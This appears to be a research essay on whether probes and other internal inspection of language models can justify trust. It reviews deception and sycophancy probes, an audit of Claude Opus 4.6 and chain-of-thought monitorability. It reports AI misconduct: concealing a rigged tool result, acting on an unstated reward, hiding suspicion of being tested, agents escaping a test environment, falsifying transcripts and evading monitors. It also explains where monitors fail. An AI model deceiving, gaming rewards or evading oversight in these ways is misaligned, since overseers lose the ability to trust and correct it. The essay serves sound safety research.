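The conditions work best together because each rules out cases that others miss. The negation detector fails the accuracy condition, and a probe that ignores "not" fails the coherence condition. The use condition rules out a subtler case. Suppose someone's uncle is always wrong about whether stock prices will rise or fall. They can forecast prices correctly by reversing his predictions, but he doesn't believe or act on the reversed forecasts. Similarly, a probe could extract accurate verdicts that the model doesn't hold.

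Later evidence is more encouraging. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) reviews work suggesting that sufficiently large models represent truth along clear linear directions. One study found a general truth direction and another that depends on whether the statement is negated, which could explain why earlier probes failed on negations.

Friedman and Duede still doubt that probes can distinguish belief from acceptance. A defence lawyer can accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it, and a model might accept a statement because the conversation calls for it. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) summarises a related criticism, that probes may find what is true from someone else's perspective. Researchers can test both possibilities by changing the practical stakes or the speaker in the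 prompt, keeping the evidence the same and checking whether the probe's reading changes.

A model's behaviour provides another check on a probe. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, infer a degree of belief from a model's outputs alone and use it to predict responses to new prompts. They find that highly capable models can usefully be described as holding beliefs. If a probe's readings regularly disagreed with such estimates, researchers would have to explain why before trusting the probe.

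### Dependence in the right direction (premise 2)

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so premise 2 needs support from an intervention. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain, while pushing its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model then recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it was using the representation.

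However, a deceptive model would also use its representation of the truth, since, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, true beliefs would help a model deceive as well as inform. The answer must therefore not only depend on the representation but also follow it in the right direction. In the pharmacist's case, changing "safe" to "unsafe" inside the model should change the answer from "yes" to "no". Yetman also ties representation to robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in conditions, so one should repeat the test with the question reworded.

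This deals with plain lies but not with misleading truths. A model that answers "Many patients take both drugs" may represent that statement as true, and its answer may change when researchers change the representation. The answer still misleads because it leaves out something else the model represents, the danger to people with kidney disease.

### Other routes to the answer (premise 3)

Finding such an omission means looking at more inspection points, and it is hard to know when to stop. Creel argues that tracing one path from input to output doesn't make a whole system transparent, since that path may be unusually simple. When Claude completed the sentence about the state containing Dallas, it reached "Austin" both through the intermediate step "Texas" and by direct association. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, regard parallel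 mechanisms as a radical difference between how models work and how humans understand.

Friedman and Duede describe a broader objection by Cappelen and Dever, who imagine a "Chomsky module" that constrains what a brain does without being directly involved in its neural circuits. Someone studying only neuron firing would never find the module, although no explanation of the brain would be complete without it. A good reply for a language model on its own is that every influence on the scores for the next token passes through activations that researchers can record. This reply is weaker for a model that searches the web or runs other software, because part of the explanation then lies outside the model.

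Even when researchers can record everything, they have to find the parts that matter. A reading at the last position after the last layer easily covers everything that determines the answer, but it may reveal little beyond the answer. Earlier points can reveal more about how the model reached the answer, but researchers have to measure how much of the answer those points account for. If they replace the representation of "safe" with "unsafe" and the model's scores move only halfway from "yes" to "no", the other half probably depends on routes they have not identified.

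### Validation on similar cases (premise 4)

According to Jacovi and colleagues, a test can justify trust only if its labels are correct and its data represent the cases in which people will rely on the system. Those cases must also not change much over time, and a good score must mean that the system can keep its contract.

Lie detectors often perform poorly on representative data. *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector* notes that researchers commonly validate them on datasets closely related to the training data. In *Did you lie*, activation-based detectors did much worse on models trained to lie than on models prompted to lie.

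Validating a detector on the lies that matter most would require a labelled collection of lies that a model told for its own reasons and successfully hid, but only a working detector could supply many of these. The problem would be smaller if truth were represented uniformly across subjects, because a representation that works for cities, chemistry and arithmetic is more likely to work for drugs. But Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against uniformity from work by Marks and Tegmark, in which the direction of truth seemed to differ even between positively and negatively phrased statements about cities.

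A safer response is to narrow the contract to a claim that tests can support, for example that a probe detects false answers to English questions about common drugs when the prompt contains no incentive to lie. The tests should include a realistic share of false answers, since this share affects what fraction of the probe's alarms are correct.

### Sincere errors (premise 5)

Suppose the first four premises hold, but the model learned about the two drugs from a leaflet that is now out of date. The model represents "safe" as true, and its answer depends on this representation and on nothing that contradicts it. The answer is still false. This sincere error can look exactly the same inside the model as a sincere correct answer, because whether the answer is true depends on the drugs.

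Even perfect detection of insincerity may therefore add little. Suppose the model's beliefs about drug combinations are right 90% of the time. It sincerely reports them in 95% of its yes-or-no answers and gives the opposite in the other 5%, regardless of whether the belief is right. Its answers are then true in

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86%

of cases. If a perfect detector removed every insincere answer, 90% of the remaining answers would be true.

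A defender of inspection can reply that a model's internal state contains more than a verdict. Beckmann and Queloz mention features for a model's confidence in its answer, and an attribution graph might show that the answer came from an irrelevant hint in the prompt. This evidence can expose a guess or bad reasoning, so it bears on truth as well as sincerity. But it won't expose an error the model holds confidently and for reasons that look good, like the one from the leaflet.

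The accuracy condition doesn't close this gap. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy only on questions with settled answers, and hope to extend the method from there to systematically false beliefs. That order is sensible, but recognising a belief as false requires comparing it with the world. Premise 5 therefore needs evidence from outside the model, such as clinical data or a record of how often the model's beliefs about drugs were true.

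### Relying on a track record

If the pharmacist needs such a record anyway, inspection may seem unnecessary. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) defend a view of this kind, called computational reliabilism, for computer simulations. In their terms, a process is epistemically opaque to someone who can't access and check all the steps that justify its result. Most scientific computing is opaque, so if justification required checking every step, scientists would be justified in believing few, if any, simulations. They argue that a result is justified if a reliable process produced it. Evidence of reliability comes from verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

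*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the view to machine learning and defines reliability as a propensity to produce true outputs most of the time. This requires more than a good track record. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on over 1,850 ID photographs to distinguish criminals from non-criminals, and reported an AUROC of 0.954. With randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, so the network had apparently found some real pattern in the photographs. Durán still denies that anyone is justified in judging a person to be a criminal from their face. A high score can result from the choice of data and settings, and reliability also depends on scientific standards and knowledge of the subject. A probe for deception could pass the same tests and be no more trustworthy than this network.

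Even when a model is reliable, inspection can provide evidence against trusting a particular answer. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes the reasons that reliability provides as defeasible, meaning that further evidence can override them. If inspection showed that a usually reliable model had recommended a drug because of an advertisement in the prompt, the pharmacist should discount that answer despite the model's record.

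Tests may also miss the cases that matter. A model that gives no dangerous answers to 10,000 test questions could still have a true rate of 3 dangerous answers in 10,000, or 300 in a million, because a model with that rate would pass such a test about 5% of the time. This calculation assumes that the test questions resemble the real ones, and it offers no assurance about a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

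An average can also hide large differences between cases. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that is no better than a coin toss overall but more accurate on some kinds of input. If an explanation helps someone identify those inputs, they can rely on the model for them, even though its overall accuracy hasn't changed.

Creel adds that scientists often have no independent way to check a computation, so looking inside it helps them find errors. But one of Creel's examples also supports the reliabilists. Researchers found coding errors in standard cosmology software by comparing the results of two packages, which is a form of robustness analysis.

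### Grounding inspection in behaviour

Friedman and Duede argue that inspection should start from behaviour observed in many settings. They take an example from neuroscience, where researchers studied how weakly electric fish adjust their electric fields to avoid interfering with one another. The researchers had applied signals to the whole fish, and learned that prey produce narrower signals only when they observed the fish catching prey. Testing with narrow signals then revealed a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. For a language model, Friedman and Duede would vary the training, the system instructions, the prompts, the available tools and how much of the conversation the model can see.

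Williams and colleagues agree that behaviour matters but deny that studying it competes with studying mechanisms. Researchers learn from unexpected behaviour what needs explaining, and they use patterns of failure to choose between proposed mechanisms. The five premises support this view, since premises 2 and 3 depend on observing how the output changes after an intervention, and premise 4 depends on tests with known answers.

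Friedman and Duede are less convincing when they say that internal evidence isn't even the largest part of what justifies trust. Two models could behave identically in every setting researchers try, even though one answers truthfully only because it represents the setting as a test. More behavioural tests would distinguish them only if that model failed to represent one of the tests as a test. An internal reading might distinguish them earlier, provided it met the first four premises.

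Researchers could also apply the test for warranted trust to inspection itself. In a trial without real patients, they would secretly replace the model with one that gives insincere answers and keep the probe and the screen the same. If the readings changed and the pharmacists relied on the model less, inspection would be contributing to warranted trust. The trial should also include a version trained on outdated leaflets. A probe for sincerity shouldn't react to that version, so the pharmacists would need outside evidence to notice that its answers were worse.

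## What internal inspection has shown about real outputs

Researchers have used internal readings to look for wrong answers, lies and unspoken suspicions in many models, including some that companies later released. A reading may support trust in one answer or in a model as a whole. It may also serve only as a warning, which gives people a reason to check when it appears but doesn't prove that nothing is wrong when it is absent.

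### Wrong answers

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers, called probes, on language models' activations to predict whether a statement was true. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that such probes often failed on sentences containing "not". In 2024, Marks and Tegmark wrote that the probes "may be identifying not truth, but other features that correlate with truth".

Bajwa and Poesio report that Marks and Tegmark also changed the activations and tested the effect on statements unlike the training data. Moving activations along the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements changed the model's true-or-false judgments more than moving them along the direction from logistic regression, the usual way of fitting a linear probe. As a classifier, the mean difference was less accurate than logistic regression in Llama 2 7B, but about as accurate in the 13B and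 70B versions. These results support the general claim that models represent truth in a form they can use. They don't show that any particular answer can be trusted, because the researchers already knew whether each statement was true.

Users usually need help with answers that nobody has checked, such as the result of a long calculation. In October 2026, Subhnil and colleagues tested whether probes on their two Qwen3 models could detect wrong answers to hard maths problems, and whether they could identify how the reasoning had failed.

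To label the failures, they went back to many points in each failed attempt and let the model finish from there, usually 8 or 16 times. If pₜ is the share of continuations from step t that reach the right answer, the best chance still ahead is

Vₜ* = max pₜ′, taken over all t′ ≥ t.

An attempt counts as lost once the share of continuations that reach the right answer falls to 0.1 or lower and stays there. Suppose eight continuations from each of steps 0 to 5 give 5, 4, 0, 3, 0 and 0 right answers. The attempt isn't lost at step 2, because three of the eight continuations from step 3 still reach the right answer. The fatal step is step 4, where the model might have made a sign error.

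The probe read the activations and estimated the probability that the final answer was right. Subhnil and colleagues counted a wrong answer as missed if the probe gave it a probability of at least 50%. In the 8B model, the results were:

| Type of failure | When the right answer goes out of reach | Wrong answers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | Before the model starts | Within 2 points of 81% |
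| Fatal step | Partway through | 81% |
| Near miss | Never, so another attempt might succeed | 47% |

The probe was nevertheless well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities matched how often the answers were right. It could be well calibrated and still miss errors because most answers were right. If a probe gives each of 100 answers an 80% probability of being right, and 80 of them are right, it is perfectly calibrated but misses all 20 errors.

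The activations also added little information beyond the text. The probe's AUROC was 0.81 in both models. A classifier that used eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger one. Subhnil and colleagues had decided in advance to credit the activations only if the probe led by at least 0.05, which it did not. Its lead was still too consistent to be due to chance, and adding its score to the text features improved the predictions.

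Probes were no better at finding the fatal step. This step tends to come late, so the researchers compared the probes with a rule that guesses a late step from the length of the attempt alone. In the 4B model, a probe trained to find the step never beat the rule in ten runs, but an average of five such probes beat it in one of two training set-ups. In the 8B model, the researchers tested only a probe that estimates the chance of success, and it did worse than the rule in all five runs.

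A classifier that read transcoder activations was more successful at distinguishing capability gaps from fatal steps. It outperformed the best method without activations by 0.055 in the 8B model and 0.049 in the 4B model, so only the 8B result met the standard. However, the classifier is usable only after someone learns that the answer is wrong.

A low score from the confidence probe is therefore a reason to check an answer. Because the probe is calibrated, a high score is also some reason to rely on an answer to a similar problem, but it is weak evidence about whether one bad step ruined the reasoning.

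### Lies and other unsafe conduct

Deception probes are meant to detect false answers that a model gives on purpose, rather than the mistakes targeted by the probe for reasoning failures. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained several deception probes on Llama 3.3 70B in 2025. They tested the probes in situations unlike the training data, including one in which the model concealed insider trading and another in which it deliberately did badly on a safety test. According to Bajwa and Poesio's summary, logistic regression was best at distinguishing deceptive replies from transcripts unrelated to deception, but the methods differed less at distinguishing deceptive replies from honest ones.

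Comparing lies with unrelated transcripts resembles monitoring, where nearly all traffic is harmless, but a probe can pass this test by detecting conversations about money and secrets. Comparing lies with honest replies in the same situation is a better test of whether the probe detects lying.

In October 2026, Bajwa and Poesio compared five probes in Llama 3.1 8B. Two used the mean difference, reading either the last token or an average over tokens. Three used logistic regression, reading the last token, an average, or an average with learned weights. They based their conclusions mainly on texts unlike the training data:

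| Behaviour | Training texts | Test texts |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 306 true facts, each cut off five words before the end, after an instruction to be honest or deceptive | 54 answers that are lies or not depending on the instructions; 742 role-played answers from characters with a reason to lie |
| High stakes | Single requests written by GPT-4o | 2,984 real conversations, labelled by GPT-4o |
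| Sycophancy | Replies to professors' claims about subjects such as cities and companies | 1,000 replies to claims about arithmetic |

The two deception tests rule out different shortcuts. In the set of 54, the honest and deceptive versions have the same question and answer, and only the background differs. For example, "I don't know who broke the window" is a lie only if the instructions tell the model who did it. A probe can't pass this test by recognising false-sounding answers, but it might pass by recognising background that gives a motive to lie. In the role-play set, the background is the same and the answers differ, so recognising a motive doesn't help. A probe that passes both tests therefore gives stronger evidence that it detects deception than one that passes only one. The smaller set can't rank probes precisely, though, because an AUROC of 0.85 on 27 lies and 27 honest answers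 has an uncertainty of about ±0.1.

The sycophancy data contain a different safeguard. In 29% of the honest examples, the professor is right and the model rightly agrees. A detector that responded only to agreement would rank every sycophantic reply above the other 71% and tie with these, giving an AUROC of

0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855.

The mean-difference and learned-weight probes all beat this on held-out examples of the same kind. If those examples had the same mix, the probes were detecting more than agreement.

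For deception and high stakes, logistic regression gave the better detectors and the mean difference gave the better directions for steering. The pattern reversed for sycophancy, which Bajwa and Poesio attribute partly to the data. A type of probe therefore can't be chosen for a new behaviour just because it worked well for another, and results from one small model are not enough to show which choices carry over to larger models.

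These three probes supply warning signals. The high-stakes probe, for example, can show which conversations deserve a closer look. Bajwa and Poesio cite work by McKenzie and colleagues in which a probe of this kind rivalled language models trained as monitors while using up to a million times less computation. However, GPT-4o labelled the real conversations, so a high score means that the probe agrees with GPT-4o's judgement of what is at stake.

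### Tracing odd behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6

Researchers must choose which behaviour a probe will detect. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in words, to investigate behaviour that nobody could yet explain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked several of these descriptions by other methods.

Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian, and the only obvious cue was the user's mention of vodka. The NLA's explanations referred to Russian even before that word appeared, and when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. In five such conversations, each answered in a different language, the explanations mentioned that language well before the reply began and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

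This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. They later found such data. This is strong evidence that the NLA's reading was useful, because it led to a prediction they could verify outside the model. Finding such a fault can help developers make a model more trustworthy, but it doesn't verify any of the model's answers.

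In a second case, the model gave a right answer but a misleading account of where it came from. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491, and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately. The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had already worked out 491 before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they influenced the answer more than the tool's result did.

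The NLA's explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues infer that the model registered the discrepancy there and had not planned to deceive. The graph supports their account of where 491 came from, but their claim that there was no plan rests mainly on where the explanations mention deception. A user could have relied on the answer for the sum, but not to learn whether the tool worked.

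The researchers tested another interpretation by changing the activation. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, whereas it always gave an odd number when the formula was left out. The reward did appear in the NLA's explanations. The researchers then steered the model with edited explanations, as they had with the rabbit couplet, changing "reward" to "penalty". This made the model give odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did.

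The edit contained no instruction to choose odd numbers, so the result is good evidence that the reading captured something the model was using. But the behaviour changed with the size of the reward and with small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the service. The experiment shows that the model can respond to a reward without mentioning it, but doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

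### Unspoken beliefs about being tested

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to check whether the audit's tests were believable. In one test, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Opus 4.6 declined to do so in one example, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the NLA's explanation included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

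To measure such suspicions, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and had a language model grade the NLA's explanation of each one. They counted a response as test-aware if at least one explanation referred to a test. Two researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97% of them.

In ordinary coding sessions inside Anthropic, the method flagged 2 of 50, or 4%, and both turned out to be conversations about designing tests. On 10 of 16 evaluations, it flagged more than 5% of responses. In seven of those ten, the model never expressed suspicion in writing. A result just above 5% means little, because with only 50 ordinary sessions the true background rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. The rule that one token is enough also magnifies small errors. If the grader wrongly flagged just 1 explanation in 1,000, independently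 at each token, it would flag

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

of responses.

There is no direct way to check whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect that belief. Measured awareness rose on all six evaluations they tried when they steered the model towards recognising a test, and fell when they steered it away. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more natural, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone in a laboratory. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

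The steering check is partly circular. The researchers built the vector by comparing a prompt that announces a test with one that doesn't, then added it to the activations given to the NLA. The NLA's explanations could reflect the added content even if the model's belief hadn't changed. Rewriting the prompts is a fairer check, but it also removes exam-like wording, which the NLA might detect regardless of what the model believes. The grader was meant to ignore explanations that only described the format, which reduces this problem.

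The blackmail test gives the clearest sign that the method misses cases, because the NLA measure detected suspicion of a test less often than Opus 4.6 stated it in writing. Part of the gap arises because the measure samples only 50 tokens from a response of several thousand. But the NLA's explanations didn't mention the suspicion even next to the words in which the model stated it. A low reading is therefore poor evidence that a model believes a situation is real, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

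A change in behaviour is better evidence that such beliefs matter. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) recounts Anthropic's earlier audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests. When researchers subtracted a vector for recognising tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. Steering can disturb a model in other ways too, so 8% isn't necessarily the rate in real use. But the result showed that the original 0% didn't justify trust in the model.

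NLAs also helped an automated auditor find the hidden motive of the model that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in reward models. SAEs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had trained on the same general texts as the NLA didn't reliably help. However, NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the auditor found in the model. When the auditor could search only the documents used before the model's later training, a plain search often revealed the motive almost immediately, and NLAs added nothing. NLAs are most useful when the training data are unavailable or too large for an auditor to know where to look.

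### How laboratories use inspection now

In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely and would work on problems where they could measure progress. Their leading example for this change was the Sonnet 4.5 audit. They had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and concluded that better reconstruction scores showed little about what SAEs could do. For example, they had predicted that a probe built from a few SAE latents would work better on unfamiliar data, but this prediction was mostly wrong. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarised Nanda's view as being that he sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking.

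The team now advises researchers to choose a "proxy task", an objective test whose results would show real progress towards the goal. They recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only if these fail. Subhnil and colleagues' comparison supports this advice, since a classifier that only counted features of the text performed almost as well as the probe.

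One reader of the post objected that people can rarely foresee the use of important science, citing Newton and Darwin. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. The change also makes trust harder to justify, because a complete account of a model might have shown that it had no hidden goal, while success on proxy tasks shows only that a method finds the kinds of problem researchers planted or already knew about.

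Anthropic has moved in the same direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, Jack Lindsey says the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its main tasks are to detect misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research. Part of the reason is a series of incidents in which Claude and other models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of such incidents want to know what the model was responding to when it acted.

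OpenAI uses activation probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring, according to *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). Later layers include a reviewing model, an investigating agent and people. A detector with many false alarms can still be useful in the first layer. The probe that raised 1,094 alarms for 100,000 outputs would reduce the reviewer's work by about 99%, even though only 95 of those alarms were right. The five deceptive outputs it missed would get through unless another layer caught them.

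Investigators do not yet routinely inspect model internals. In July 2026, agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, notes that neither OpenAI's report nor the one by the outside evaluator METR mentions activations or interpretability. METR relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts and found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of those it evaluated. OpenAI believes its monitor of written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in if it had been running.

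Written reasoning may become less useful. Researchers at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models that are better at predicting text can also solve harder problems without writing out their steps. Some kinds of training also make models better at controlling what they write. The researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

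The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reached a similar conclusion on 2 December 2026, after warning in May that the means of overseeing AI systems were likely to erode. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, reports that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing out any working, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

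AISI also tested a monitor that can see only a model's actions, by telling models to escape from simulated test environments. In the weakest of these environments, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes runs in which the model refused, which made up 64% of all its runs. AISI used a pre-release version of the model without its safeguards. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

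AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. Losing that reasoning would also make internal methods harder to validate. Hollinsworth and colleagues, for example, selected the lies for their test by looking for written reasoning that revealed the model's hidden goal. The missed suspicions in the blackmail test are known only because Opus 4.6 had written them down.
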